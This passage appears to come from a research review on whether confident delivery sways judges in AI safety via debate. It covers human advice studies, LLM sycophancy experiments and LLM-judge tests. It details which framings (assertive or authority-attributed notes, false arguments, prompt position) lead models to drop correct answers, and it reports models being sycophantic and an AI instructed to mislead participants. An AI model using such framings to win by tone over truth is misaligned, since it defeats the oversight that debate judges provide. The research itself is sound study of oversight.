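Sah and colleagues suggest that feedback did not protect the students in Price and Stone's experiments because they had little reason to concentrate, as they made no forecasts of their own and apparently earned nothing for accuracy. The two advisers' confidence also differed by only 15 points, compared with an average of 65 in the weight-guessing task, so the students may not have noticed that one adviser was badly calibrated. If so, a debater who exaggerates moderately could keep an advantage that a blatant exaggerator would lose.

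### A judge without an answer key

A debate judge is usually in the same position as the participants who received no feedback. When checking a claim is possible but takes effort, such as looking up the passage around a quotation, the judge is more like the participants who had to pay to check. Discouragingly, those participants checked least when the adviser sounded most certain.

The opponent can do some of the checking. If a debater shows that the other side has confidently misquoted a text, the judge gets the kind of evidence that reversed opinions of the two witnesses. This helps only if the judge can verify the error and the debater with the false answer makes such errors more often than its opponent. An honest debater who confidently gets a minor detail wrong would be open to the same attack, even if its main answer is right.

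A judge may also learn something about advisers without feedback. Pescetelli and Yeung's experiments give some support to their theory that people can do this by comparing advice with their own opinions. In the first experiment, 46 people repeatedly judged which of two briefly displayed boxes contained more dots, and they saw each of four advisers about a hundred times. Two advisers were right 80% of the time and two 60%. At each level, one adviser was calibrated, meaning it was always right when it said "I'm sure", while the other's expressed certainty was unrelated to its accuracy. All four sounded sure equally often, so participants could not simply favour the most confident one.

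Participants rated the accurate and the calibrated advisers as more competent, with no reliable evidence that feedback changed this. But among the 23 people without feedback, neither the effect of accuracy nor that of calibration was clearly significant on its own. These people could answer about 70% of the questions correctly without advice, which gave them a useful standard for judging it. Someone judging a single debate on an unfamiliar subject has neither this standard nor a hundred earlier encounters to learn from. In two further experiments, Pescetelli and Yeung made the advisers' opinions depend on the participants' initial judgments, and participants then misplaced their trust in the ways the researchers' theory predicts.

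The effect of confidence may also depend on who is judging. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, gave people the Cognitive Reflection Test, a short set of problems with tempting wrong answers. People with low scores took high confidence as a sign of expertise. People with high scores tended to take it as a sign of incompetence, unless the situation suggested that a forecaster could be certain. The pattern held whether people evaluated one forecaster or chose between forecasters, on subjects including financial advice and sports results.

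Choosing reflective judges would therefore change what debaters gain from sounding sure, but it might not stop them from using tone to persuade. Palmeira and Heath also found that advisers who make several predictions can seem more expert if their confidence varies, even if they are less confident on average. Variation can be informative, but it is as easy to produce as certainty. A debater could hedge a few unimportant points and then state the disputed one with certainty.

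### Advisers and debaters who want to win

Radzevick and Moore (2011), in *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*, studied people trying to sell their advice. In one experiment, advisers competed with other sellers, and in another, each adviser had a single customer. Advisers were overconfident in both experiments, though more so when they competed, and their overconfidence helped them make sales.

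Moore had already presented work on such a market at a conference in 2009. According to *Humans prefer cockiness to expertise*, a press report copied on the blog Crossing Wall Street, buyers had to guess people's weights and could buy advice. Before buying, they saw how confident each adviser was, but not which weights the adviser had chosen. More confident advisers attracted more buyers from the start, and advisers then gave increasingly precise answers from round to round. This trend disappeared when buyers had only one adviser to accept or refuse. In later rounds, buyers tended to avoid advisers who had been wrong, but their preference for confidence was stronger.

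A market with several sellers resembles debate because rivals compete for one listener's approval, while a single seller is closer to consultancy. By this comparison, debate might produce more exaggeration than consultancy. But the markets lacked the restraint that Irving and colleagues expect in debate, where an opponent can expose bad arguments. Sellers could not criticise one another's advice, and buyers chose among them by confidence before seeing it. The experiments do show that rivalry alone does not restrain exaggeration. If opponents in a debate do not attack unjustified certainty, or the judge ignores them when they do, competition may push both sides towards the same confident tone.

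Advisers who exaggerate to make a sale may still know how uncertain they are, but debaters sometimes convince themselves. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022) found that competitive debaters came to believe in the sides they were randomly assigned to argue. A random assignment is unrelated to the merits of a case, so any confidence it produces is equally likely to support a true or a false answer. In the judge's problem, both sides would sound sure more often, but the gap between them would not widen, so the judge would learn no more from their tone than before. Penalising false confidence also becomes less effective, because a proper scoring rule does not undo the effect of an assignment on what debaters believe.

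Debaters can be just as unrealistic about their chances of winning. The college debaters in Meer and Van Wesep (2007) gave themselves a 65% chance on average. Since the average across both sides must be 50%, many of them were overconfident, unless the people who answered were much stronger than their opponents. An overconfident debater may sound sure of winning without meaning to deceive, so a judge who looks for signs of bluffing would miss the error.

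Other people can also inflate a speaker's confidence. Wixted and Wells (2017) describe how an investigator might tell an eyewitness who has hesitantly identified a suspect that the choice was clearly right. The witness then expresses more confidence when next asked, and the jury eventually sees an honest witness who is confident but mistaken. Confidence is therefore best recorded early. If a debater gives a probability before learning which side it will argue, the assignment cannot influence that probability, but it might influence one given after several rounds of advocacy.

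### People who take advice from an AI

The listeners in these studies heard from human or fictional advisers, who usually gave only a short judgment. A language model can also explain itself at length and answer questions. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reported four experiments on how people respond to such advice. The AI adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments and GPT-5 in the fourth, both models from 2025. The experiments did not vary how confident the AI sounded, so they cannot show how hedging would have affected people's responses. They do show how far people can judge a fluent adviser by its record and its arguments.

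Participants answered 30 two-option questions, mostly on physics, probability, logic and general facts. They then discussed five of these with an AI adviser instructed to defend a particular answer. In the first four conversations, the AI was always right, right half the time or never right, depending on the participant's group. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's original answer. The table shows how many participants adopted the AI's answer in the fifth conversation.

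| Participants' starting point | AI's earlier record | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure (experiments 1 and 2) | Always right | 95% | 90% |
| | Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| | Never right | 61% | 89% |
| Sure and correct (experiment 3) | Always right | 67% | 38% |
| | Never right | 21% | 48% |

Participants with feedback learned the correct answer after each conversation. Those without feedback followed an AI that had been wrong four times in a row about as often as one that had always been right (the difference between 48% and 38% was not significant). This agrees with what Sah and colleagues found for human-style advice, and it seems less hopeful than Pescetelli and Yeung's result. One reason may be that participants had originally answered half of the discussed questions wrongly and agreed with the AI on half of them, so they could not judge its accuracy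 by comparing its advice with their own opinions.

Feedback mainly reduced trust. In the fourth experiment, where everyone received feedback, GPT-5 changed the minds of 83% of the participants who disagreed with it in the first conversation, before it had a track record, compared with 50% for human advisers. After four correct answers, its rate was 90%, which was not significantly higher. In the first experiment, even people who noticed that an AI was often wrong could not tell why. They thought honest mistakes were about as likely as the true explanation, which was that somebody had told it to mislead them.

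### Whether true answers were easier to defend

For debate, it matters whether an AI is more persuasive when it defends a true answer. The figures highlighted in Jones and colleagues' abstract, 67% against 21% with feedback and 48% against 38% without, do not measure this, because they come from the last conversation of the third experiment, in which the AI always defended a false answer. Each pair compares advisers with different records.

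The first two experiments varied whether the AI's final answer was true, and neither found an advantage for the truth. In the first, the AI succeeded 76% of the time with true answers and 82% with false ones, a difference well within chance. The planned test found an advantage for the truth only in the fourth experiment, where human advisers succeeded 65% of the time when they defended true answers and 33% when they defended false ones. For GPT-5, the figures were 78% and 63%, a difference just short of significance. The advantage looks smaller for the AI, but the experiment did not establish that it differs between humans and the AI.

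Jones and colleagues then pooled the AI's first and last conversations from all the experiments, leaving out those in which the answer's truth depended on the adviser's record. The AI's success rate was 81% for true answers and 71% for false ones. Most of this gap came from participants who were initially confident. In the fitted model, true answers had an advantage of about 1 percentage point when the participant was 50% confident and about 17 points at 90%. Participants who were confident in the right answer resisted false arguments, but the AI could lead uncertain participants away from the right answer almost as easily as towards it.

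Some of the advantage may also have come from the AI conceding. It conceded in 8% of conversations when it had to defend a false answer, but in only one of 1,467 when its answer was true. With the concessions left out of the pooled analysis, the advantage fell just short of statistical significance. However, the AI may have conceded where the participant had a strong case, so excluding those conversations could understate the benefit of being right. GPT-5 never conceded in 702 conversations. A debater trained to win would presumably not concede either, and the judge would then have to find the flaw without that help.

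In the third experiment, some participants had no conversation and saw only a message stating, without reasons or hedges, that a particular answer was correct. The message persuaded 17% of participants in the last trial, while conversations persuaded 42%. Flat certainty was therefore much less persuasive than an explanation, but the experiment had no hedged version of the message, so we can't tell how much the certainty contributed. In the earlier trials without feedback, conversations were also more persuasive for true answers than for false ones (81% against 48%), while the bare messages were not (25% against 32%). Something about exchanging arguments seems to have favoured true answers, at least when participants held strong opinions.

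The human advisers in the fourth experiment also had to defend answers regardless of what they believed. In the last conversation, advisers defending a false answer succeeded 43% of the time if they had originally chosen it and 26% if they had not. The evidence that belief changed the advantage of true answers was borderline in these conversations and somewhat stronger across all conversations in which the two people disagreed. If the pattern is real, debaters who talk themselves into a false position may become better at defending it. The self-persuasion that Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele observed would then be a problem for the judge even when no debater lies.

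All these conversations were closer to consultancy than to debate, because nobody else in them argued for the other answer. A debate judge who knows little about the subject is like the uncertain participants, who had almost no protection against a false argument. But in a debate, an opponent could give the judge the objections that confident participants thought of themselves.

### From advice tasks to debates

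In the weight-guessing task, the advice was a number with a percentage attached, and participants had nothing else to help them decide whether to trust it. A debate judge also has arguments to consider, so confidence should matter less if the judge can follow them. Pulford and colleagues thought their results suggested this, because better-informed partners prevailed more often with shapes, which are hard to discuss, than with faces. But the face task was also harder and had nine options instead of two, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of having reasons to discuss.

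The listener's knowledge of the speaker's motives may also change the result. Pulford and colleagues studied pairs who shared a financial interest in the right answer, and left open what happens when partners partly compete. Sah and colleagues expected people to trust advisers differently if they knew how the advisers earned their pay, but did not test this. A debate judge knows that both sides want to win, and so might discount both debaters' certainty equally, which would not offset a difference in tone between them.

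Most of the listeners were students, and small prizes gave them limited reason to think hard. It is unclear whether higher stakes make people follow advice more or less. Laboratory studies generally find that people give advice too little weight. *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (2025), a study of a game show, found that contestants gave advice relatively high weight and asked for it more when the stakes were higher, though it did little to improve their estimates. According to the study, tightly controlled experiments may not represent advice-taking in public, high-stakes settings. The laboratory results are therefore poor estimates of how much confidence sways a professional judge.

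The laboratory tasks most resemble debate when the judge cannot follow the argument, as in Barnes and Christiano's hidden-flaw debates. The judge then has little more information than the participants who received a weight and a percentage from a stranger. When those participants had no feedback, they followed the more confident adviser.

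## Experiments on language models contradicted by a confident speaker

Researchers also study language models as listeners. They ask a model questions with known answers, tell it that it is wrong on the ones it answered correctly, and measure the share of those answers it gives up. They count giving up a correct answer as sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the person it is talking to at the expense of accuracy.

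Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, showed that sycophancy was common among commercial assistants. They traced it partly to the human ratings that developers use in training, because raters tend to reward agreement. Laban and colleagues, also in 2023, found that asking "Are you sure?" made models change their answers and lowered their accuracy. *Truth Decay* (2025) extended the test to challenges repeated over several turns.

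These tests could not isolate the effect of confidence, because a user who writes "No, the answer is definitely Belgrade" names an answer, rejects the model's own answer and expresses certainty in the last message the model reads before it replies. Several studies from late 2026 vary these factors separately.

### Changing one phrase at a time

Ni (2026), in *Position Matters More Than Channel*, tested Qwen3.5-27B, an open model released in February 2026, on 300 multiple-choice questions it had answered correctly in all seven screening trials. Ni added a note to each prompt naming the wrong option the model was most likely to choose. The assertive note read "The answer is B" and the hedged one "I think the answer is probably B, but I am not sure." Ni attributed the note to the session's organiser, a named professor of the subject or another participant. Some notes also included a false argument,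 which Claude Opus 5.5 wrote to be as persuasive as possible.

Without a note, the model was wrong 0.9% of the time. On average, assertive wording produced 16 percentage points more errors than hedged wording when the note came without an argument, and 27 points more when it came with one. The table shows the error rates for two of the three speakers and two of the three positions in the prompt.

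| Note | Alone, before the question | Alone, after the options | With argument, before the question | With argument, after the options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organiser, assertive | 29.3% | 49.9% | 90.0% | 81.9% |
| Organiser, hedged | 9.3% | 12.2% | 64.5% | 32.0% |
| Participant, assertive | 12.5% | 17.8% | 66.1% | 26.8% |
| Participant, hedged | 6.1% | 6.6% | 48.0% | 21.0% |

The effect of assertive wording depended heavily on who was speaking. When the note came after the options and included an argument, assertive wording added 50 points to the error rate if the speaker was the organiser, but only 6 points if the speaker was the participant. The participant's argued note in this position is the closest match to a debate speech, because a debater has no authority over the judge, gives reasons, and usually speaks after the judge has seen the question. Adding the false argument to the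 participant's hedged note raised the error rate by 14 points, more than assertive wording did. These figures compare single cells of the table, so they are less certain than the averages.

The note's position also mattered. A note without an argument did the most harm when placed just before the model's answer, while one with an argument did the most harm when placed before the question. Moving a note from the end of the system message, where developers put standing instructions, to the start of the user's message changed the error rate by only a few points. Earlier comparisons of system and user messages usually also moved the text relative to the question, so they mostly measured the effect of position.

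Ni repeated part of the experiment with a second, independently written prompt and found smaller effects in the same direction. The model often didn't finish its answer with this prompt, and only the effect of assertive wording kept the same direction no matter how Ni counted the unfinished answers.

Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, tested more models and wordings. They gave 14 open models about 42,000 factual questions, either alone or with a user's correct or incorrect opinion, phrased in 21 ways. Stated confidence was one of the three features that mattered most. "I am not very sure that the answer is X" was the least persuasive wording whether X was right or wrong. The most persuasive was "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?" When X was wrong, this wording lowered average accuracy from 57% to 28%. Attributing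 the answer to an expert in the area was the next most harmful wording and lowered accuracy by 16 points.

In both studies, an opinion had more influence when a third party was the expert. In Ni's experiment, attributing the note to an organiser or professor instead of another participant added roughly 10 points to the error rate without an argument and 25 with one. Seo and colleagues found that accuracy differed by at most 2 points between users who said they were experts and users who said they were not. This seems to conflict with Ni's result, but in Seo's comparison the claim to expertise came from the user, and the self-described experts still wrote "I think the answer is X".

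### The named answer and the speaker's stance

A contradiction can also persuade a model by supplying an alternative answer. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, separated the answer a message names from what the speaker does with it, such as agreeing or objecting. In the main experiment, Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, answered 200 trivia questions, 119 of them correctly. Tran then continued each conversation in several ways.

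| Follow-up message | Correct answers lost (of 119) | Wrong answers corrected (of 81) |
|---|---|---|
| Asks the model to answer again | 5 | 0 |
| Agrees with the model | 8 | 2 |
| Says the answer is wrong, offers no other | 71 | 12 |
| States a wrong answer | 77 | 1 |
| Says the model is wrong and states a wrong answer | 30 | 0 |
| States the right answer | 10 | 57 |
| Says the model is wrong and states the right answer | 15 | 65 |

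Most of the 15 losses in the last row are artefacts of automatic scoring. Tran concludes that the model's answer is influenced by the answer named in the message, not by the message's stance. The column of corrected answers supports this, since the model seldom fixed a mistake unless the message contained the right answer. The same held for other small models and question sets.

The losses are harder to reconcile with that conclusion. The model lost 71 correct answers after an objection that named no alternative, almost as many as after a plainly stated wrong answer. Tran interprets this as added randomness, because the objection made the answers less stable without favoring a particular alternative. In a debate with two possible answers, however, a judge who abandons one can only choose the other, so an empty but confident objection could win the debate for the wrong side. Hostility did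 not generally help, though, as a wrong answer caused fewer losses when an accusation accompanied it.

Hedging made little difference in Tran's experiment. Messages that named the right answer corrected an average of 27.5% of 200 wrong answers across 27 everyday phrasings, and "I think it's" followed by the right answer corrected 29.5%. The other two studies found large effects of hedging, possibly because "I am not sure" openly admits doubt, while "I think it's X" is an ordinary way to state an opinion. The models and questions also differed. The wrong answers Tran tested came from Qwen2.5-7B, and they may have been easier to change than the answers Ni's larger model had given correctly seven times in a row.

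If the difference lies in the wording, a debater gains little by removing an occasional "I think" but loses a lot by admitting that it might be wrong. That would penalise the honest admissions of uncertainty that Irving and colleagues wanted judges to reward. The experiments do not test extreme displays of confidence, such as writing in capital letters or claiming that an argument is irrefutable.

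### How strongly users state their opinions

In *Ask Don't Tell*, a UK AI Security Institute study, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) tested how models respond to different degrees of expressed certainty. They took 40 debatable yes-or-no questions, such as whether couples who share a mother tongue have stronger bonds, and rewrote each as a plain statement, a belief ("I believe...") and a conviction ("I am convinced..."). Two models graded the replies of GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 0 to 15 for sycophancy, which included excessive agreement and flattery.

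Questions drew almost no sycophancy, and the other forms scored higher by about 24% of the scale. Among these, sycophancy rose from plain statements to beliefs to convictions. The statistical model's estimates were −0.14, 0.72 and 0.82, so nearly all of the increase came between statements and beliefs.

Dubois and colleagues treat the three forms as rising levels of certainty, but a plain statement such as "Al dente pasta is preferable to soft pasta" contains no hedge. It is assertive by Ni's standard, yet the models were less sycophantic towards it than towards "I believe". They may have been responding to a sign that the user held the opinion and wanted it confirmed. The results also cannot show whether certainty makes models answer wrongly, because the questions have no clear right answers. The most effective remedy was to turn the user's claim into a question before answering it, which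 worked better than telling the model not to be sycophantic.

### Tentative, confident and repeated challenges

Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026), in *Knowledge After Collapse*, tested a wider range of challenges. Two of the researchers wrote twelve, ranging from "I might be misremembering, but I think the answer is" to "I'm very confident that the answer is". They compared these with a standard flat contradiction, using questions that each model had answered correctly in two different wordings. On average, the twelve challenges were less effective than the flat contradiction, by 13 points for Qwen 3.5 4B, 22 for Llama 3.2 3B and 29 for an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1.

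The challenges' effectiveness varied widely around the average. For the Qwen model, the weakest challenge was 22 points less effective than the standard one and the strongest was 8 points more effective. Confidence cannot account for all of this variation, because the challenges also differed in whether they cited a source or asked the model to reconsider. The differences between individual wordings are also uncertain, because there were only 23 to 37 eligible questions per model. Any one pair of sentences is therefore weak evidence about the effect of confidence.

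Dutta and colleagues also tested whether repetition adds to the pressure. They presented a contradiction, a claim of certainty, an insistent repetition and an appeal to authority, either one at a time over four turns or all together in the last turn. Qwen 3.5 4B adopted the false answer in 51 of 110 conversations when the challenges came one at a time and in 21 when they came together. For Llama 3.2 3B the figures were 69 and 59 out of 105, a difference that was not statistically significant after correction, and for the DeepSeek model they were 57 and 58 out of 80. Repeating a confident claim in every round might therefore help a debater with some judges but not others.

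Models that adopted a false answer could sometimes still give the right one. In 46 cases where Llama 3.2 3B had adopted a false answer, it answered correctly 16 times when asked again with the whole conversation in view, and 42 times when the earlier conversation contained only the question and a neutral acknowledgement. This is of little help in a debate, where the judge has to decide with the debaters' claims in view.

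Giving the models correct evidence did not reliably prevent errors either. In another test with the same three models, Dutta and colleagues paired a false correction with a verified passage that contradicted it. The models gave the right answer in only 24 of 115 cases, although they accepted a true correction without any evidence in 108. They apparently followed the claim in the message even when the passage showed it was false. Nobody pointed out the contradiction to them, as an opponent in a debate could.

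### How much the model matters

How often a model adopts the false answer varies far more between models than between wordings. Under the full four-turn pressure, Llama 3.2 3B adopted it in 96% of eligible cases and Qwen 3.5 9B in 55%. Dutta and colleagues also tested larger models through online services on a separate set of questions, and these adopted the false answer much less often (4% for Gemma 4 31B, 8% for GPT-OSS 120B and 22% for Qwen 3.8 27B). Ni cites an even larger contrast from Kumar and Chopra (2026), in which a note from a "verified source" overturned 45% of Qwen3.5-27B's correct answers and fewer than 1% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's.

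The large effects of assertive wording in Ni's experiment therefore come from a model that is unusually easy to sway, and they probably overstate the danger for the strongest models on questions those models can answer. But people want to use debate for questions the judge cannot answer alone. Ni describes earlier work by Liu and colleagues (2025) in which models rarely followed mistaken peers on facts the models knew, but almost always did so on questions nobody could answer. So even a strong judge may be easy to sway when the question is hard enough.

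### Models that listen to other models

In a group discussion, the confident speaker is another model, which gives an argument along with its answer. *CRAwDAD* (Vamosi and Forkert, 2026) had two open reasoning models from 2025, Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, discuss 10,112 questions about cause and effect. One model answered first and gave its confidence as a percentage. The other looked for flaws in the answer, and if it disagreed, the two exchanged up to two more replies. Either could change its answer, and there was no judge.

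Both models changed their answers more often when their opponent was more confident. Vamosi and Forkert say it is unclear whether the models responded to the stated confidence or whether the more confident critiques were also better arguments. Question difficulty could also explain the pattern, because both models were less confident on harder questions, where it is also harder to argue convincingly. To separate these explanations, an experimenter would have to change the stated percentage without changing the argument.

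The models' stated confidence was also a poor indicator of whether they were right. The first speaker was prompted to be confident, neither model ever reported confidence below 60%, and both were generally as confident when wrong as when right. Yet the discussions raised Qwen3's accuracy from 84% to 89% and DeepSeek's from 78% to 87%. Following the more confident model could hardly have produced gains this large, so much of the improvement must have come from the arguments or from the stronger model's ability to press its case. In 577 cases, discussion corrected a first speaker who had been more than 90% confident in a wrong answer.

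Qwen3 was better than DeepSeek at persuading its partner. Its replies were about three times as long, addressed the other model's points more directly and seemed more persuasive to a non-expert even when they were wrong. More than a fifth of DeepSeek's replies were 100 characters or shorter. A confidence score would not measure these differences in delivery, and they may have affected the outcome as much as the score did.

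In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) measured how much a peer's answer and its reasoning each sway a model. Each discussion was between three copies of the same model, either Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B or Gemma-4-E4B. When a model disagreed with a peer, they showed it only the peer's final answer, or only the peer's reasoning with the final line removed, and measured the log-odds it gave to the peer's answer over its own previous one. For the Qwen model, the answer alone shifted the log-odds towards the peer's answer by 0.59, and the reasoning alone by 1.31. If the model had started evenly split between the two answers, these shifts would have raised the probability of the peer's answer to 64% and 79%.

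Reasoning therefore had more influence than the bare answer, which fits Ni's finding that a false argument does much more harm than a note alone. This does not show that good reasoning was responsible, because removing the last line leaves in place the argument's tone and any earlier mention of the answer. Batra and colleagues' result limits how much a bare assertion can explain, but they did not compare confident and hesitant versions of the same reasoning, so the effect of confident delivery on an argument remains unknown from their experiment.

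The experiments also tested how the models responded to descriptions of the peer. In all three models, describing the peer's track record on similar questions as strong or poor had more effect than describing the peer as a professor or an ordinary member of the public. A professor with a poor record had less influence than a peer with no description. People similarly discount a confident adviser once they know how often the adviser is wrong, but the models were responding only to a label in the prompt. In a debate, such a label would help only if it came from someone other than the debaters.

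Models often settled on a new answer before writing any reasons for it. Batra and colleagues interrupted models that were about to change their answers and made them choose immediately after reading their peers' messages. The Qwen model's choice already matched its eventual answer in 65% of cases, compared with 22% when it reconsidered without hearing from anyone. The other two models' choices matched in 52% and 49% of cases after they read their peers' messages. A judge's written explanation may likewise come after the decision, so it is weak evidence of what persuaded the judge.

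Discussion improved accuracy by about one percentage point over a simple vote on the initial answers, and for the Llama model even that gain could be due to chance. Compared with letting each model reconsider alone, discussion also raised the share of questions on which all three copies agreed on a wrong answer, by 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points. After twelve rounds, the copies' errors were so closely correlated that the three were equivalent to just over one independent voter, so a confident consensus among them would deserve little more weight than one model's opinion. Models that yield may also express more confidence than was expressed to them. Dutta and colleagues' models gave a false answer under pressure in 124 replies, and in 123 of those they stated at least 80% confidence.

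### Wrongful yielding and wrongful stubbornness

A model that disagrees with a better-informed speaker should usually switch to the speaker's answer, just as Ben does well to defer to Ava. If confident speakers are usually better informed, the model also has reason to take confidence into account.

A model cannot improve its score on the basic pushback test by deferring to a confident speaker. The test includes only questions the model has answered correctly and only false challenges, so every change of mind counts as an error, and a model that ignored every challenge would get a perfect score. The experimenters also assign confidence without regard to the truth, so giving weight to it can only hurt a model's score. A strong response to confidence may still be a mistake in judging debates, but these tests alone do not show that it is irrational elsewhere.

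A fair test also needs true corrections of wrong answers. It then measures two rates, which Ni takes from *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026). Unsupported yielding is the share of correct answers that a model gives up after bad advice. Rational updating is the share of wrong answers that it fixes after good advice, and wrongful stubbornness is the share that it fails to fix.

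Ni measured both rates on 100 questions that Qwen3.5-27B got right in three to five of the seven screening trials. After the model had answered each question once, a new prompt repeated the question with a note from another participant. In some conditions, the prompt also included the model's earlier reasoning and answer before the note.

| What the model saw | Correct answers lost to a wrong note | Wrong answers fixed by a correct note |
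|---|---|---|
| Note alone | 27.6% | 80.2% |
| Note with an argument | 40.2% | 95.0% |
| Earlier reasoning, then a note alone | 1.9% | 23.3% |
| Earlier reasoning, then a note with an argument | 20.5% | 71.4% |

Showing the model its earlier reasoning before a note that gave no argument prevented nearly all losses of correct answers, but the model also rejected most of the true corrections. Part of this drop in corrections occurs even without a note, because a model that can see its earlier reasoning changes its answer less often. After adjusting for this, the rate of corrections due to the note still fell by 40 percentage points, with a plausible range of 15 to 64. When the notes included arguments, showing the earlier reasoning halved the losses of correct answers, and the model still accepted most of the true corrections.

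The protection did not depend on the model recognising the reasoning as its own, since the same text protected correct answers about as well when Ni presented it as another participant's solution. Batra and colleagues, however, found that a text had much more influence when they labelled it as the model's own. Their models had to choose between competing responses, so the label could determine which one they favoured, while Ni's model saw only one worked solution. A debate judge who has not yet written an opinion is closest to the first two rows of the table, where the model was easiest to sway in either direction. A judge who records an opinion after every round may become harder both to mislead and to correct.

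Seo and colleagues found that hedged suggestions had the least influence whether they were right or wrong, so a hesitant speaker causes fewer errors but also corrects fewer. In the Llama 3 and Mistral models, confidence made a larger difference when the suggestion was right. Larger models in the study resisted wrong suggestions better, but they were no better at correcting their own mistakes when the user offered a wrong suggestion.

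Attempts to make models resist false claims can also make them reject true corrections. Dutta and colleagues tested a rule for models that changed their answer during a conversation. The model answered the question twice more without seeing the conversation, and the rule accepted its answer only if both replies agreed. Across two models, this removed the only two cases in 200 where a false answer had persisted. But on a separate set of 200 true corrections, the number of right answers fell from 163 to none, because the model no longer had the corrections when it answered again.

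Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, trained models for two separate goals. The first was pressure independence, meaning that a model's answer does not change with the speaker's insistence or authority, and the second was evidence responsiveness, meaning that the answer changes with the evidence. The reward had separate terms for resisting pressure, staying faithful to the context, being consistent, not simply agreeing and being factually correct. The training reduced sycophancy in all five models tested, by up to 17 points on an outside test in which a user suggests an answer.

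Confidence is evidence when it comes from someone like Ava, but it may be mere pressure when it comes from a debater. A judge trained to ignore confidence would therefore miss the evidence Ava's provides, while one trained to use it would be easier for the debater to exploit.

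## Experiments on judges who read a whole debate

A debate judge can compare two speakers, whereas a model in a pushback test responds to only one. The simplest way to test the effect of tone on a judge is to take a right answer and a wrong one, add words of certainty or doubt to either, and see whether the judge's choice changes. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) reports such a test, called EMBER, on five models from 2023 and 2024. The added phrases, such as "very confidently" and "I'm not sure", came from the 20 expressions of certainty and 20 of doubt that language models use most.

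In one part of EMBER, the judge saw an instruction and two responses, only one of them right, and had to choose between them. The table shows how often three of the judges picked the right response, averaged over both orders of presentation.

| Right response | Wrong response | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Hedged | 94.1% | 95.5% | 96.2% |
| Certain | Hedged | 89.4% | 93.5% | 94.8% |
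| Plain | Certain | 84.1% | 90.4% | 95.1% |
| Plain | Plain | 77.0% | 88.5% | 93.3% |
| Certain | Plain | 67.4% | 83.3% | 90.9% |
| Hedged | Certain | 52.2% | 75.8% | 90.3% |
| Hedged | Plain | 46.8% | 72.0% | 88.3% |

Hedging hurt a response the most. Llama-3-8B picked the right response 89% of the time when that response sounded certain and the wrong one hedged. When the tones were swapped, the judge's accuracy fell to 52%, about the same as guessing. The same swap lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by less than five points. Explicit certainty also hurt a little, since all five judges did better when the wrong response claimed certainty than when it was plain. A debater facing these judges would do best to state its answer plainly, without mentioning its confidence. Some of the penalty for certainty may be a reaction to clumsy wording, though, as one response read "5 seconds is very confidently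 the same as 5,000 milliseconds".

When both responses contained the same kind of phrase, each judge's accuracy stayed within four points of its accuracy on plain responses. This fits the judge's problem, in which accuracy depends on the gap between the two sides' confidence, not on how confident they are overall.

Tone mattered more when neither response contained an obvious error. In another test, Llama-3-70B judged answers from GPT-4o against answers from the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo. Both answers in a pair could be right, or both wrong. Llama-3-70B preferred GPT-4o's original answers 58.6% of the time and its hedged answers 22.8% of the time.

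Some judges penalised hedging even when they were given the right answer. In the other part of EMBER, the judge compared a single answer with a reference answer and marked it right or wrong. GPT-4o accepted 93% of one set of correct answers in plain form but 74% in hedged form, and Llama-3-8B's acceptance rate fell from 95% to 48%. GPT-4-turbo was slightly more lenient towards the hedged versions. A few hedges, such as "I cannot provide a definitive answer", look like a refusal to answer, which a strict grader could reasonably mark down.

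Nine people graded a sample of the same answers and were correct about 87% of the time, whether the answers were worded plainly, confidently or with hedges. They had the reference answers, so they could ignore the tone and compare each short answer with its reference. A debate judge has no reference answer, and Sah and colleagues found that people without one followed confident advisers.

### A forceful falsehood against a neutral truth

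In *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, Agarwal and Khanna (2025) ran debates on questions from TruthfulQA, a set built around common misconceptions. They tested five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Each debate used three copies of the same model. One explained the right answer neutrally, another defended a wrong answer forcefully and without expressing doubt, and the third picked the winner. Each side spoke once, so neither could reply to the other.

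Agarwal and Khanna's main measure is the Confidence-Weighted Persuasion Override Rate, which weights each verdict by the judge's confidence rather than the debater's. It is the judge's total confidence in the verdicts it got wrong, divided by its total confidence in all verdicts. They calculate this confidence by multiplying the judge's own rating by a figure based on its token probabilities.

A judge that gets two debates out of ten wrong has an unweighted error rate of 20%. If its confidence was 0.9 in both mistakes and 0.5 in the eight correct verdicts, its weighted error rate is 31%. If its confidence was instead 0.5 in the mistakes and 0.9 in the correct verdicts, the weighted rate is 12%. The weighted rate therefore distinguishes confident mistakes from hesitant ones, which matters when the judge's confidence sets a debater's reward. It does not measure how much a debater gains by sounding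 confident.

The experiment cannot answer that question either, because the forceful speaker was always wrong and the neutral one always right. A judge that ignored tone and guessed would also have picked the wrong side half the time. Separating the effects of tone and truth would require some forceful speakers to be right and some neutral ones to be wrong, as in EMBER. The results do show that small judges can report high confidence in wrong verdicts. Most of the models reported less confidence when they were wrong, but Phi-4 14B, one of the largest, still reported fairly high confidence. The weighted error rate was generally lowest when the arguments had a limit of 90 to 120 words.

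### Rhetorical devices before human judges

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, studied how rhetoric, as distinct from truth, affects human judges, but they did not test confidence. They had language models debate who was guilty in four detective stories. One side accused the culprit, and the other accused an innocent suspect whom many readers had suspected. Each side made three speeches, in which it could interpret the evidence but not invent any.

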